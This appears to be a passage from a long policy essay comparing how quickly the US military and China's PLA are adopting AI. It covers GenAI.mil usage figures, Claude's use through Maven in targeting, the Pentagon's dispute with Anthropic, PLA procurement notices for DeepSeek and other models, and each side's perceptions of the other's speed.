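The Pentagon's leaders know it has a reputation for slowness and have set out to change it. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI Acceleration Strategy, which directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force on the principle that "speed wins". *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the strategy's two main tools: a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any rule on testing, contracting or hiring that isn't required by law, and a requirement that the department adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

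These tools target the bureaucratic and testing barriers, which the department has the most power to change. They do much less about training, doctrine or factories. Kane and Chaudhry think that clearing away the old rules was necessary, but that adoption will stay within a few keen offices without people and systems to evaluate and spread new tools. The department missed the strategy's July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main projects and, as of August, had not commented on their progress.

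The Pentagon had already reorganised its central AI office in August 2025, placing it under the official in charge of research and engineering instead of directly under the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared that this would sideline the office, but its acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it can now move much faster. He is hardly neutral, though the growth of the department's chatbot platform gives his claim some support.

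That platform is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. The Pentagon had signed contracts that year worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These total at most $800 million, less than 0.1% of a year's defence budget. Before GenAI.mil, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about half a million were using it nearly every day, according to a senior official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

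Other published counts don't agree with these. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described all 1.5 million as daily users, which is hard to reconcile with half a million near-daily users three months later. The weekly figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) is larger than the all-time total from the official quoted a day earlier. The total may have levelled off, since it was already close to 1.7 million at the start of July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The most cautious reading is that over half the department has tried GenAI.mil and about one person in six depends on it.

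Even on that reading, GenAI.mil spread very fast by Pentagon standards. But people use it mostly for paperwork. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT joined the platform, the Pentagon approved it for planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents, and that suggested uses included filling in travel forms. These uses don't change what a unit does in a war or threaten anyone's standing, so Horowitz's theory would predict quick adoption. Officials plan to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks too. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that he was scared by how much computing power all this would need.

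The rollout of ChatGPT shows how far the department is from meeting its 30-day rule. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February, and Pentagon staff could first use the product 203 days later, on 31 August. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that it first went through months of security testing. Civilian office workers could already use ChatGPT in a browser during that time. Later ChatGPT models may well arrive sooner, now that the product is on the network.

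### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The strongest evidence that adoption is not slow comes from the war with Iran. Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project, began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone video and satellite images. The current version, the Maven Smart System from the company Palantir, also helps commanders choose and prioritise targets. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to produce roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. They say this was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

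Steckler cites an intelligence official's estimate that staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven. By the same estimate, software that recognises objects in images raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. If the official's estimate is right, Maven could have processed all 13,000 in under three days. Preparing targets therefore probably no longer limited the campaign, and a better model would have added little without more aircraft, more munitions or faster approval.

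This helps explain why Steckler can accept these figures and still think that the US military is adopting AI slowly. He argues that the bombing was faster and larger but did not change how the United States fights or bring strategic success. He compares it with Vietnam, where commanders could tell very little from the number of bombs dropped about whether they were winning. That seems a fair objection to calling Maven a revolution, but it is a weaker reason to call the Pentagon slow. Trained staff used the software every day in a large war, and by September 2026 more than 100,000 people in the department were using it, which meets any ordinary definition of adoption.

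### The dispute with Anthropic

A political dispute also interrupted adoption during the same months. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In July the Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors until 1 September to do the same, an earlier deadline than the Pentagon's, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

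Courts have since ruled both for and against the Pentagon. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the blacklist, according to Deutscher's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers and each court ruled on a different one. The Washington judges split two to one and delayed the effect of their decision, and Anthropic was considering a further challenge, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

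*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not wait for the courts and by mid-September was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, with October as the target. Officials described the move as fast-tracked, but more than half a year had passed since the original order. The war and the lawsuits may explain part of the delay. But replacing a model is slower when people have built their daily work around it, so the time it took is some evidence of how much the military had come to depend on Claude.

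The dispute doesn't seem to have slowed the Pentagon's adoption of AI as a whole. It kept Claude off GenAI.mil, but on 1 May the department raised the number of frontier AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Maven had also continued after a similar dispute in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in it and Google let its contract lapse. The Pentagon can lose months of work on one product when a company refuses, but the refusal matters much less if several competitors sell something similar.

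### The lag by type of use

How long the Pentagon takes to adopt AI depends heavily on what it wants the AI to do, and also on the starting date used. Times in the table start when the technology, or the programme built on it, first became available.

| Type of use | Starting point | Adoption so far | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Commercial chatbots, late 2022 | About 500,000 near-daily users in September 2026 | 3 years to general access, nearly 4 to this level of use |
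| Intelligence analysis | Start of Maven, 2017 | More than 100,000 Maven users in September 2026 | At most 9 years |
| Targeting support with language models | Commercial chatbots, late 2022 | Use throughout the Iran campaign, early 2026 | A little over 3 years |
| Autonomous weapons | Army trials pairing drones with helicopters, 2006 | People still pilot almost all drones | 20 years and unfinished |

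The figure for intelligence analysis is an upper limit, since some analysts were using Maven long before it had 100,000 users. The starting point for autonomous weapons is the most debatable, because the drones of 2006 had little autonomy. Counting from Replicator in 2023 would give three years so far, with adoption still unfinished.

Language models reached targeting staff sooner than they reached most of the Pentagon's office workers, despite the higher stakes of targeting. This was partly because Maven already had a contract, connections to classified data and trained users, so the Pentagon could add Claude to a working system. Anthropic signed its $200 million contract in July 2025, and Claude was helping to choose targets in Iran about eight months later. Work on Maven had begun about eight years before that contract, and a military without a similar system could not expect to catch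 up just by buying a better model.

The premise that adoption is slow holds up best for autonomous weapons. Steckler reports that even in Ukraine, where the pressure to automate is intense, every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Steckler expects the United States to eventually have many cheap drones that people steer and far fewer large autonomous ones. One example of the large kind is the YFQ-44A, an unmanned escort for fighter jets that has room for the computers and sensors it needs.

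Scharre's estimate that the US military is five to ten years behind the frontier is too pessimistic for language models, which the military took up for both office work and targeting in three to four years, but it may be too optimistic for autonomous weapons. If software that speeds up existing work is enough to decide a war between the United States and China, the claim that the US military is adopting AI slowly is already doubtful. The claim is much stronger if winning would require large numbers of autonomous weapons and units that have reorganised to fight with them.

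## How slowly is the Chinese military adopting AI?

The PLA publishes nothing like the GAO's audits or the Pentagon's counts of chatbot users, so outsiders work mostly from speeches, military journals and procurement notices, in which PLA units describe what they want to buy. These sources are good evidence of what the PLA hopes to do with AI and fairly good evidence of what worries its officers, but poor evidence of what its units use.

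### "Intelligentized" warfare

In 2020 Xi Jinping described the modernisation of the PLA as a sequence of mechanisation, informatisation and "intelligentization". Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain these terms in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND. Mechanisation means acquiring modern weapons that match other major militaries' in number and quality. Informatisation means getting digital data out of those weapons and connecting them. Intelligentization means using AI to manage that data, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons. The order matters because software that combines reports from many radars is of little use to a unit whose radars can't yet share data.

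Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers with PLA ties. Many of the articles discussed the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. *PLA Daily*, the military's main newspaper, ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen the kill chain. Official media also often covered logistics, such as running warehouses and supplying the front. Horowitz's theory would predict quick adoption in logistics, which threatens no commander's standing, and slower adoption in the kill chain, where faster software takes decisions away from people. But Maven shows that a military can also adopt AI quickly in the kill chain if it already has the right system in place.

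The PLA's deadlines concern the whole force rather than AI specifically. By 2027, the centenary of its founding, it must be capable of a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, according to the Pentagon report quoted by The Washington Times (2025). Xi also wants it to "basically complete" its modernisation by 2035 and to be a "world-class" military by the middle of the century, which usually means 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In testimony to a congressional commission, Stokes (2024) described AI as central to these plans. But the PLA could meet the 2027 goal with ships, missiles and very little AI, or miss it despite using a great deal of AI, so progress towards these goals is weak evidence of how quickly it is adopting AI.

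China's state-owned arms companies have struggled to develop the technology that intelligentization needs, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The government's remedy is military-civil fusion, a policy of getting companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology and people. As a result, PLA units post many of their requests publicly so that firms with no military contacts can bid, which also lets foreigners read them.

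### What the PLA asks for, and who supplies it

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software that would find American ships and submarines, predict social unrest from news and social media, or make and detect deepfakes. One wanted to score people by the dangerous websites they had registered on, including gambling and loan sites that might leave them open to extortion.

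Most of the budgets were small, and many units wanted the finished product three to six months after signing a contract. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that many were probably trial purchases, and that the PLA may not have expected much from any single one. Trial purchases are a sensible way to learn what works, but many units required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the start-ups that military-civil fusion is meant to bring in.

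CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers the next step, 2,857 contract awards from the same two years. State-owned companies and defence research institutes still led, but "nontraditional vendors", firms from outside the old arms industry that report no state ownership, won 764 of them. In 2021 CSET had already found that most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment were private companies founded after 2010.

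Of the 1,560 organisations that won awards, 1,222 (78 percent) won only one contract in two years. If a successful trial normally led to a larger order from the same supplier, more of them should have won a second contract. The awards therefore suggest that the PLA tries many things and has scaled up few of them. But two years is a short time, and the PLA may well classify the most important follow-on orders.

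### DeepSeek and other commercial models

Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* says that until January 2025, analysts generally thought China was several years behind the United States in military AI. That month, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said rivalled OpenAI's. By March, a PLA unit in Anhui province was asking for a DeepSeek-compatible cyber range, a practice ground for attacking and defending networks, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

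The PLA issued a notice requesting a model two months after its release, which is very fast. Pentagon staff got ChatGPT 203 days after OpenAI announced that it was coming. But the 203 days ended when staff could use the product, while the two months ended when the PLA only requested one.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's model and run it on their own computers, so the company can't withdraw it from the PLA. The Pentagon lacked this advantage in its dispute with Anthropic. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes later notices that depend on the PLA running models itself. In one, from May 2026, the PLA wanted four families of commercial models to help write software and build AI agents on an internal network with no internet connection. In another, it wanted DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen to draft medical records and assist with clinical decisions. The earliest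 request that IANS mentions dates from October 2024, before R1 existed, and was for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network.

It is harder to tell how common such requests are. Reuters found DeepSeek in about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025, according to Taiwan News. That is tiny compared with the average of about 4,500 AI-related requests a year in CSET's collection, although a unit can request a language model without naming one. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) draws on a larger set of tenders, but Reuters could not verify all of them, according to The Jerusalem Post. Cheung and Lau report that PLA experts imagine DeepSeek being used throughout the command and intelligence system, but that some powerful PLA institutions back it while others remain sceptical.

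PLA researchers use American models too. Recorded Future judges it very likely in *Artificial Eyes* that Chinese military intelligence has used models from Meta and OpenAI alongside Chinese ones. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that researchers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help train their own military AI.

Cyberwarfare is probably where access to models matters most, and Scharre expects the fastest adoption there. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House's China committee, cites an American developer's finding from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest downloadable model could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had thought it too dangerous for general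 release. People associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees have "moderate confidence" that these visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but they published no account of what the visitors discussed.

### What a tender leaves out

Procurement notices can show that a unit wanted a product and perhaps that a company won the contract, but not whether the product worked, whether the unit trained with it or whether anyone still uses it. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot measure adoption. The House committees found no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

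The Anhui unit wanted DeepSeek to provide "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in its cyber range. A notice dated 10 July, which the House committees cited in November 2026, described a cyber range with DeepSeek and the same two capabilities. The notice may have come from a second unit that copied the first, which would be a sign of rapid spread. Or it may have been for the same project, which had still not been built.

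Analysts who judged the United States this way would have overestimated Replicator roughly tenfold and missed that Army units were leaving their Shadow drones behind.

The notices can also make the PLA look slower than it is because they exclude classified purchases, which probably include its most important systems. They are hard to check, since those in CSET's collection are no longer online and CSET does not cite individual documents.

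### Obstacles that Chinese authors describe

PLA authors write quite openly about the obstacles to adopting AI. Wang and colleagues found that they worry about scarce data and inadequate algorithms. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no recent combat to collect data from, while the Pentagon's AI strategy lists combat data among America's advantages. Scarce data makes models harder to test as well as to train, because the best way to check whether a model will work in battle, without using it in one, is to try it on data that resemble real combat.

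PLA authors also worry about commanders who don't understand AI. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA values decision-support software partly because it doubts its officers' judgement. But an officer who can't assess a situation unaided may also be unable to tell when the software is wrong. Some PLA authors fear "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the system has selected, and others fear hidden backdoors and enemy interference.

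Trust is also a political matter. *PLA Daily* has long assured readers that machines may sort sensor data and draft options but will not replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the newspaper may no longer be able to keep that promise. PLA units also have two leaders, a military commander and a political commissar. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *Peace Disease*, argue that this could cause confusion in combat and slow the PLA's reactions. Party leaders see this arrangement as a strength because it protects their control, so they are unlikely to give it up for speed.

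Wang and colleagues found very little in the same literature about escalation or about AI that escapes its operators' control. If PLA officers worry about these dangers as little as they write about them, such fears won't slow adoption much. But this inference is quite uncertain because, as Wang and colleagues warn, journal articles may not reflect what the PLA does. Authors who want money for data or training also have a reason to stress how badly the PLA needs them. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, an earlier study of 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, found many authors already concerned that the PLA was behind in fielding AI.

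Foreign evidence about chips is better. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's advanced chips because Huawei's and Cambricon's still trail them, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). 吳's *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (2026) adds that PLA-linked organisations repeatedly sought restricted Nvidia chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) found no significant fall in the number of AI chips that PLA-linked buyers acquired after the United States tightened its export controls in 2022.

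A shortage of chips probably limits how widely the Chinese military can use AI more than it limits the first uses. A headquarters can run a downloaded model on a few servers, but giving a whole military daily access takes far more computing power. That demand worries the Pentagon's AI chief even though the United States doesn't face export controls on chips.

### The purges

Xi has removed many senior officers, including operational commanders and members of the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces. Investigators have also targeted the arms industry. Jones and colleagues describe corruption that could leave the PLA with defective weapons, false maintenance records and false training certificates. They add that Xi may be choosing replacements more for loyalty than for skill.

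There is little direct evidence of how this has affected AI purchases, but it has probably made officials more cautious. An official who has seen colleagues lose their posts over corrupt contracts has good reason not to sign an unusual contract with a young company. On the other hand, Xi has made AI a priority, and a new commander may want to show enthusiasm for it. Small purchases, at least, continued during the two years that CSET studied. Li Shangfu, who had earlier run the PLA's equipment department, was removed as defence minister in October 2023, in the middle of that period.

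False records may matter more for AI adoption than missing generals. If units invent training results, they can invent AI results too, and then even China's leaders won't know how much AI the military has adopted.

American officials think that the build-up has survived the purges. The Pentagon's latest annual report on Chinese military power, from December 2025, concludes that China is still progressing towards its 2027 goal (Erickson, 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*). A three-star American general gave much the same assessment in April 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). However, shipyards and missile factories can keep filling orders that officials approved years ago. New kinds of purchase need new decisions, so the purges could slow the adoption of AI even while the number of ships keeps rising.

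The Pentagon report also covers information warfare, one likely use of language models. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes its judgement that Beijing "almost certainly" sees operations to influence what people think as a key part of its pressure on Taiwan. This fits the PLA's requests for deepfake software, but the judgement concerns Beijing's aims and does not show how many units can carry out such operations.

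### The case that China adopts faster

*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, argues the opposite. It describes a Chinese "whole-of-nation diffusion model" in which Xi sets the direction and military-civil fusion lowers the barriers between companies and the PLA. The PLA can then procure a commercial technique and spread it through the force by awarding further contracts and experimenting with doctrine. The United States, by contrast, has to overcome the separate interests of its services and agencies.

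There is good evidence for the first part of this account, that PLA units ask for commercial models quickly and many private firms win contracts. The evidence that the PLA then scales up what works is much weaker. FPRI cites CSET's data on contract awards, but 78 percent of the winners in that data appear only once.

Manufacturing is a stronger argument. A consultancy estimates that China now spends more than the United States each year on military equipment (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 2026). The Chinese company DJI sold so many cheap drones in the United States that police forces, farmers and power companies came to rely on them. American manufacturers of military drones have to do without Chinese parts, which is expensive, while Chinese manufacturers have them close at hand. If cheap drones with AI guidance prove most important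 in a war, China could produce more of them than the Pentagon could easily match, and its soldiers could learn to use them quickly, as Ukrainians have.

But production is only part of adoption. Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to have serious trouble with targets it has not planned for and with operations that combine several services. A military would want AI for both tasks, and both require units to share data and commanders to give up some control. The list is one-sided because Jones and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, but they also acknowledge that China has improved in almost every area.

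### How wide is the uncertainty?

The DeepSeek cyber range gives a rough lower limit for the PLA's adoption lag. The Anhui unit published its notice two months after R1 came out. If it took a few months to choose a supplier, and the supplier met a typical deadline of three to six months, the unit could have had a working system by the end of 2025 and trained with it routinely in early 2026. The lag for this one unit and one use would then be a little over a year.

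There is no comparable upper limit on how long adoption takes. Commercial chatbots appeared in late 2022, and four years later no public evidence shows that the PLA uses language models routinely and at scale. It may already do so in secret, or it may be years away. The US military took three to four years, which falls inside the range for China, so it isn't possible to tell from the public record which of the two is faster with language models. Adoption will probably be slow for uses that require the PLA to reorganise, given the obstacles its own authors describe.

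The difference matters a lot in the simple model of leads. If two militaries start on the same day and one needs four years to adopt AI while the other needs ten, the faster one gets as much as 60 percentage points ahead. If the United States needs four years but the PLA needs only two, China gets as much as 50 points ahead.

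## Does each side expect the other to be slow?

The two governments know more about each other than outsiders do, but the argument that slow adoption calms the arms race holds only if American officials expect the PLA to adopt AI slowly and Chinese officials expect the same of the Pentagon. In public, though, Americans tend to worry that China is adopting AI faster, while Chinese writers tend to worry that the United States is already ahead.

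### American views of Chinese speed

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, warned that the United States was not ready to compete in the AI era and that China could lead the world in AI within a decade. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. That proposal was about building models, and a country could reach AGI first without its army using it.

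Other warnings are about adoption itself. In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), Michèle Flournoy, who had been the Pentagon's policy chief under President Obama, argued that the US government struggles to adopt AI quickly and at scale. She listed its obstacles in detail, from inflexible funding to a shortage of people who can test AI. She wrote much less about China, and in effect compared American practice with Chinese policy. She said that China's policy of fusing civilian and military work "eliminates barriers" and lets the PLA draw on Chinese companies "whenever it likes". CSET's later work on PLA contracts suggests that this is too simple, since many units shut out young companies.

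Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the same comparison in 2025, just over six months after leaving office. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said that bureaucracy, Congress and the big defence contractors hold the Pentagon back, and that the PLA is "better situated" to adopt AI quickly. He said this made him nervous and should be a "kick in the pants" for both parties. Sullivan had seen secret intelligence on China for four years, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he made the comparison in one sentence and gave no examples.

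*Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) discussed several races. Colin Kahl, another former Pentagon policy chief, counted adoption by national security agencies as one of them. He thought the United States was months ahead in models and probably years ahead in chips, but that in almost every other race China was either much closer or "eating our lunch".

Republicans in office seem to share this view. Sam Bresnick, who studies Chinese military AI at CSET, says in The Star's *The AI race* (2026) that Trump administration officials conclude from looking at China that they must get commercial technology into the U.S. military. The Pentagon's January 2026 acceleration strategy fits this, since it treats adoption as what FPRI calls an "operational race". If Bresnick is right, the belief that China is adopting AI quickly is already affecting what the Pentagon does.

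Bresnick and his colleagues have themselves helped make China look quick. In an essay summarised in Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, they describe a PLA that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and an American purchasing system that has long moved at a "glacial pace". Their study of PLA requests shows that the PLA is quick to experiment, but experimenting is only the beginning of adoption.

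### Chinese views of the United States

Chinese military writers are much less impressed by their own side. In Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET, most Chinese authors thought the United States was ahead in the military use of AI. Several based this on publicly reported American tests. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy", though Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still keeps some data on paper.

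An earlier CSET study of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 found that Chinese experts overestimated American military AI compared with what public sources reported. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment. CSET compared their fears to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

More recent statements are similar. In Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Tsinghua researcher Sophie Wushuang Yi says that Chinese academic writing openly acknowledges that China cannot close the overall gap for now. She also thinks China's official position is more cautious than Western coverage usually suggests.

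But the Chinese articles mostly describe a large American lead, not American speed, and a slow military could have a large lead if it started early. In the simple model of leads, Chinese writers worry about the head start, while American officials worry about the number of years each side needs. Both could be right if the PLA is behind but catching up. Even then, neither side would have much reason to relax, because China would want to close the gap and the United States would want to keep it open.

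Chinese experts seem willing to join an arms race even though they fear one. Most of those Bresnick cites thought that new military technologies could encourage arms racing and pre-emptive strikes, but still appeared to favour developing them as China's best chance of winning a future war. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which examines 140 Chinese articles, quotes one by Wang Li of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. Wang describes American research plans as an attempt to widen the gap with potential opponents, and concludes that China "urgently needs to catch up".

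Each side also says that the other is less restrained. Flournoy warned that China might not observe the same ethical limits as the United States, particularly on fully autonomous weapons. News reports in early 2026 described Pentagon talks with AI companies about using AI to search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses. In the reports, a person familiar with the Pentagon's position called this a response to China's "lack of guardrails". Asked about the reports, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

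The evidence that either side lacks scruples about military AI is weaker than the other suggests. A rival without scruples should be faster, since it can skip tests and approvals. Many of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study, though, had misgivings about using AI that soldiers can't trust, and some worried about losing control of it. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of losing control in their later sample, but Bresnick had deliberately concentrated on articles about obstacles, where such worries are more likely to appear.

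### The exceptions

A few people do say their own side is ahead. In March 2026 the Modern War Institute at West Point concluded that the US armed forces had a "commanding" AI lead over China, according to Military Times. The institute cited American limits on chip exports and the number of data centres, with more than 4,000 in the United States and about 400 in China. Those figures measure how much AI a country could run, and are weak evidence of how much its military units use. Some Chinese officers are also optimistic about the future. Liu Guozhi, a general who once worked for the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

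The perceived American lead also doesn't extend to every use of AI. Chen Yi-fan, a professor at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Military Times that the PLA had already overtaken the US military in AI for drone swarms. One reason he gave was that China has drone carriers in service, so he may be judging the ships as much as the software.

CSET's study of the 58 articles comes closest to the calming argument. CSET disputes the idea that the US military lags behind the PLA in adopting AI, citing the obstacles that Chinese authors describe. It therefore advises American leaders to avoid arms racing and to weigh each system's costs before pursuing it.

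However, the same study recommends that the United States keep the PLA short of data, people and chips, and says it is unclear whether China would respond to American restraint with its own. These recommendations are in tension, because Chinese officials who can see that Washington is trying to keep them slow have an extra reason to hurry.

### Why the rival looks faster

Officials see their own military's obstacles directly but learn about their rival's plans mostly from announcements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each military starts 100 AI projects, announces 50 of them and gets 10 into routine use. Officials at home deal with the 90 that stall. Officials abroad read the 50 announcements, perhaps see a few of the successes in an exercise, and hear about hardly any of the failures. Each side could therefore conclude that the other was adopting AI faster, even if both were equally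 slow.

The language barrier probably strengthens this effect for Americans. PLA authors complain at length in Chinese journals, but Bresnick notes that English-speaking experts have examined relatively few of these articles. Earlier English-language research focused on leaders' speeches and official plans, which CSET considers poor guides to what a military is developing. The PLA's stated ambitions can sound alarming. Wang and colleagues quote Fu Wanjuan, a professor at a PLA university, who describes the aim as "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries".

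Alarm also helps to win money, which makes people with a financial interest more likely to give warnings, though it doesn't make those warnings false. Flournoy disclosed that she advised one company that supplies AI to the US military and had advised another. Wang Li's employer makes electronics for the PLA. In his conversation with Kahl, Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment mentioned that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said the United States would lose the AI race unless it lifted regulations. Chivvis thought this fairly self-interested and worried about "threat inflation". Kahl, who thinks the competition is real, said it was "ridiculous" to claim that Huawei was close behind Nvidia.

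Chinese authors have another reason to praise the Pentagon. Bresnick points out that openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. It is probably safer to write that the Americans are far ahead and China must invest more than to write that a particular PLA programme has failed. CSET found in the earlier articles that Chinese experts often use the gap to justify faster research and more spending.

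Slowness can itself produce alarming talk, because leaders may have to demand speed more forcefully in public when their bureaucracy resists change. Hegseth told the Pentagon that "speed wins" because he thought it was too slow. He was mainly addressing his own department, but Chinese planners can also read the strategy, which officially promises that the United States will move faster.

Officials may be less worried in private than they sound in public. An official who has read secret estimates could think that the PLA is struggling and still emphasise the danger when asking Congress for money. Journal articles also cannot show what Xi and his generals believe, and Bresnick does not claim that the authors he read have any influence on them. Public warnings still matter, because legislators act on them and rivals hear them.

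### What each side can see

Missile silos take a long time to build and show up in satellite photographs. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan for The Cognitive Revolution, pointed out that nobody can observe what is happening inside a data centre in the same way. Routine use of software is also hard to judge from above, because a headquarters that relies on a targeting program every day may look much like one that installed it and never opened it.

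Chinese analysts have the easier task because the United States publishes so much. They could follow Replicator's delays in the American press and read GAO's list of unfilled posts. But some published figures can lead to overestimates. A planner in Beijing who saw only GenAI.mil's total number of users, and didn't know that they mostly use it for paperwork, might think the US military had changed how it fights. The Chinese experts CSET studied overestimated American capabilities even though they had plenty of American material available. That evidence ends in 2020, so Chinese analysts may have improved since.

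American analysts have less evidence, mainly procurement notices, journal articles and the successes that state media choose to show. In January 2026 Chinese state television broadcast a test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. In March an official military website reported that the navy was fitting the frigate *Qinzhou* with an AI algorithm to cover blind spots in its air defences, according to Military Times. Analysts can't tell from these reports whether the swarm would survive jamming or whether any other ship will get the algorithm.

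The calming argument depends on each side seeing that the other is slow. Slowness is particularly hard to see because it consists mostly of things that don't happen, such as training that a unit never held or software that nobody used. An intelligence agency might find no signs of adoption because the rival is slow, or because the rival is good at keeping secrets.

### How Chinese observers read the Iran war

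The use of AI in a war is much harder to hide. A few days into the American campaign against Iran, Horowitz told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that the Chinese "pay super close attention to everything we do". He still thought, as he long had, that the Pentagon adopted AI too slowly. By 1 April, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026), PLA commentators were writing more about the American use of AI in war.

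The Chinese government's first public response was to condemn it. On 11 March Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, warned against the unrestricted military use of AI and against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. He said the world of *The Terminator*, a film in which machines fight humans, could one day become real, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*.

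Six weeks later, *PLA Daily* drew a different lesson. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that the newspaper described the war as the first in which AI had been part of the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning strikes and assessing the results. The newspaper called this a "turning point" and urged the PLA to speed up its own use of AI. A government can condemn a weapon and also want it, so the two statements are compatible, but only the newspaper's was advice to the PLA.

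The commentary is good evidence that the war made the US military look fast to at least some Chinese observers, but not of how much AI contributed. Emelia Probasco, one of the CSET researchers who studied the PLA's requests, told ChinaTalk that she didn't know exactly what Central Command was doing with Claude. She said that some of what Maven does is move data around without AI, and that Claude is very good at dull jobs such as writing the daily report. Chinese observers would find it even harder than an American specialist to judge how much of the campaign's speed came from AI, and might credit the software with work done by experienced staff and a large air force.

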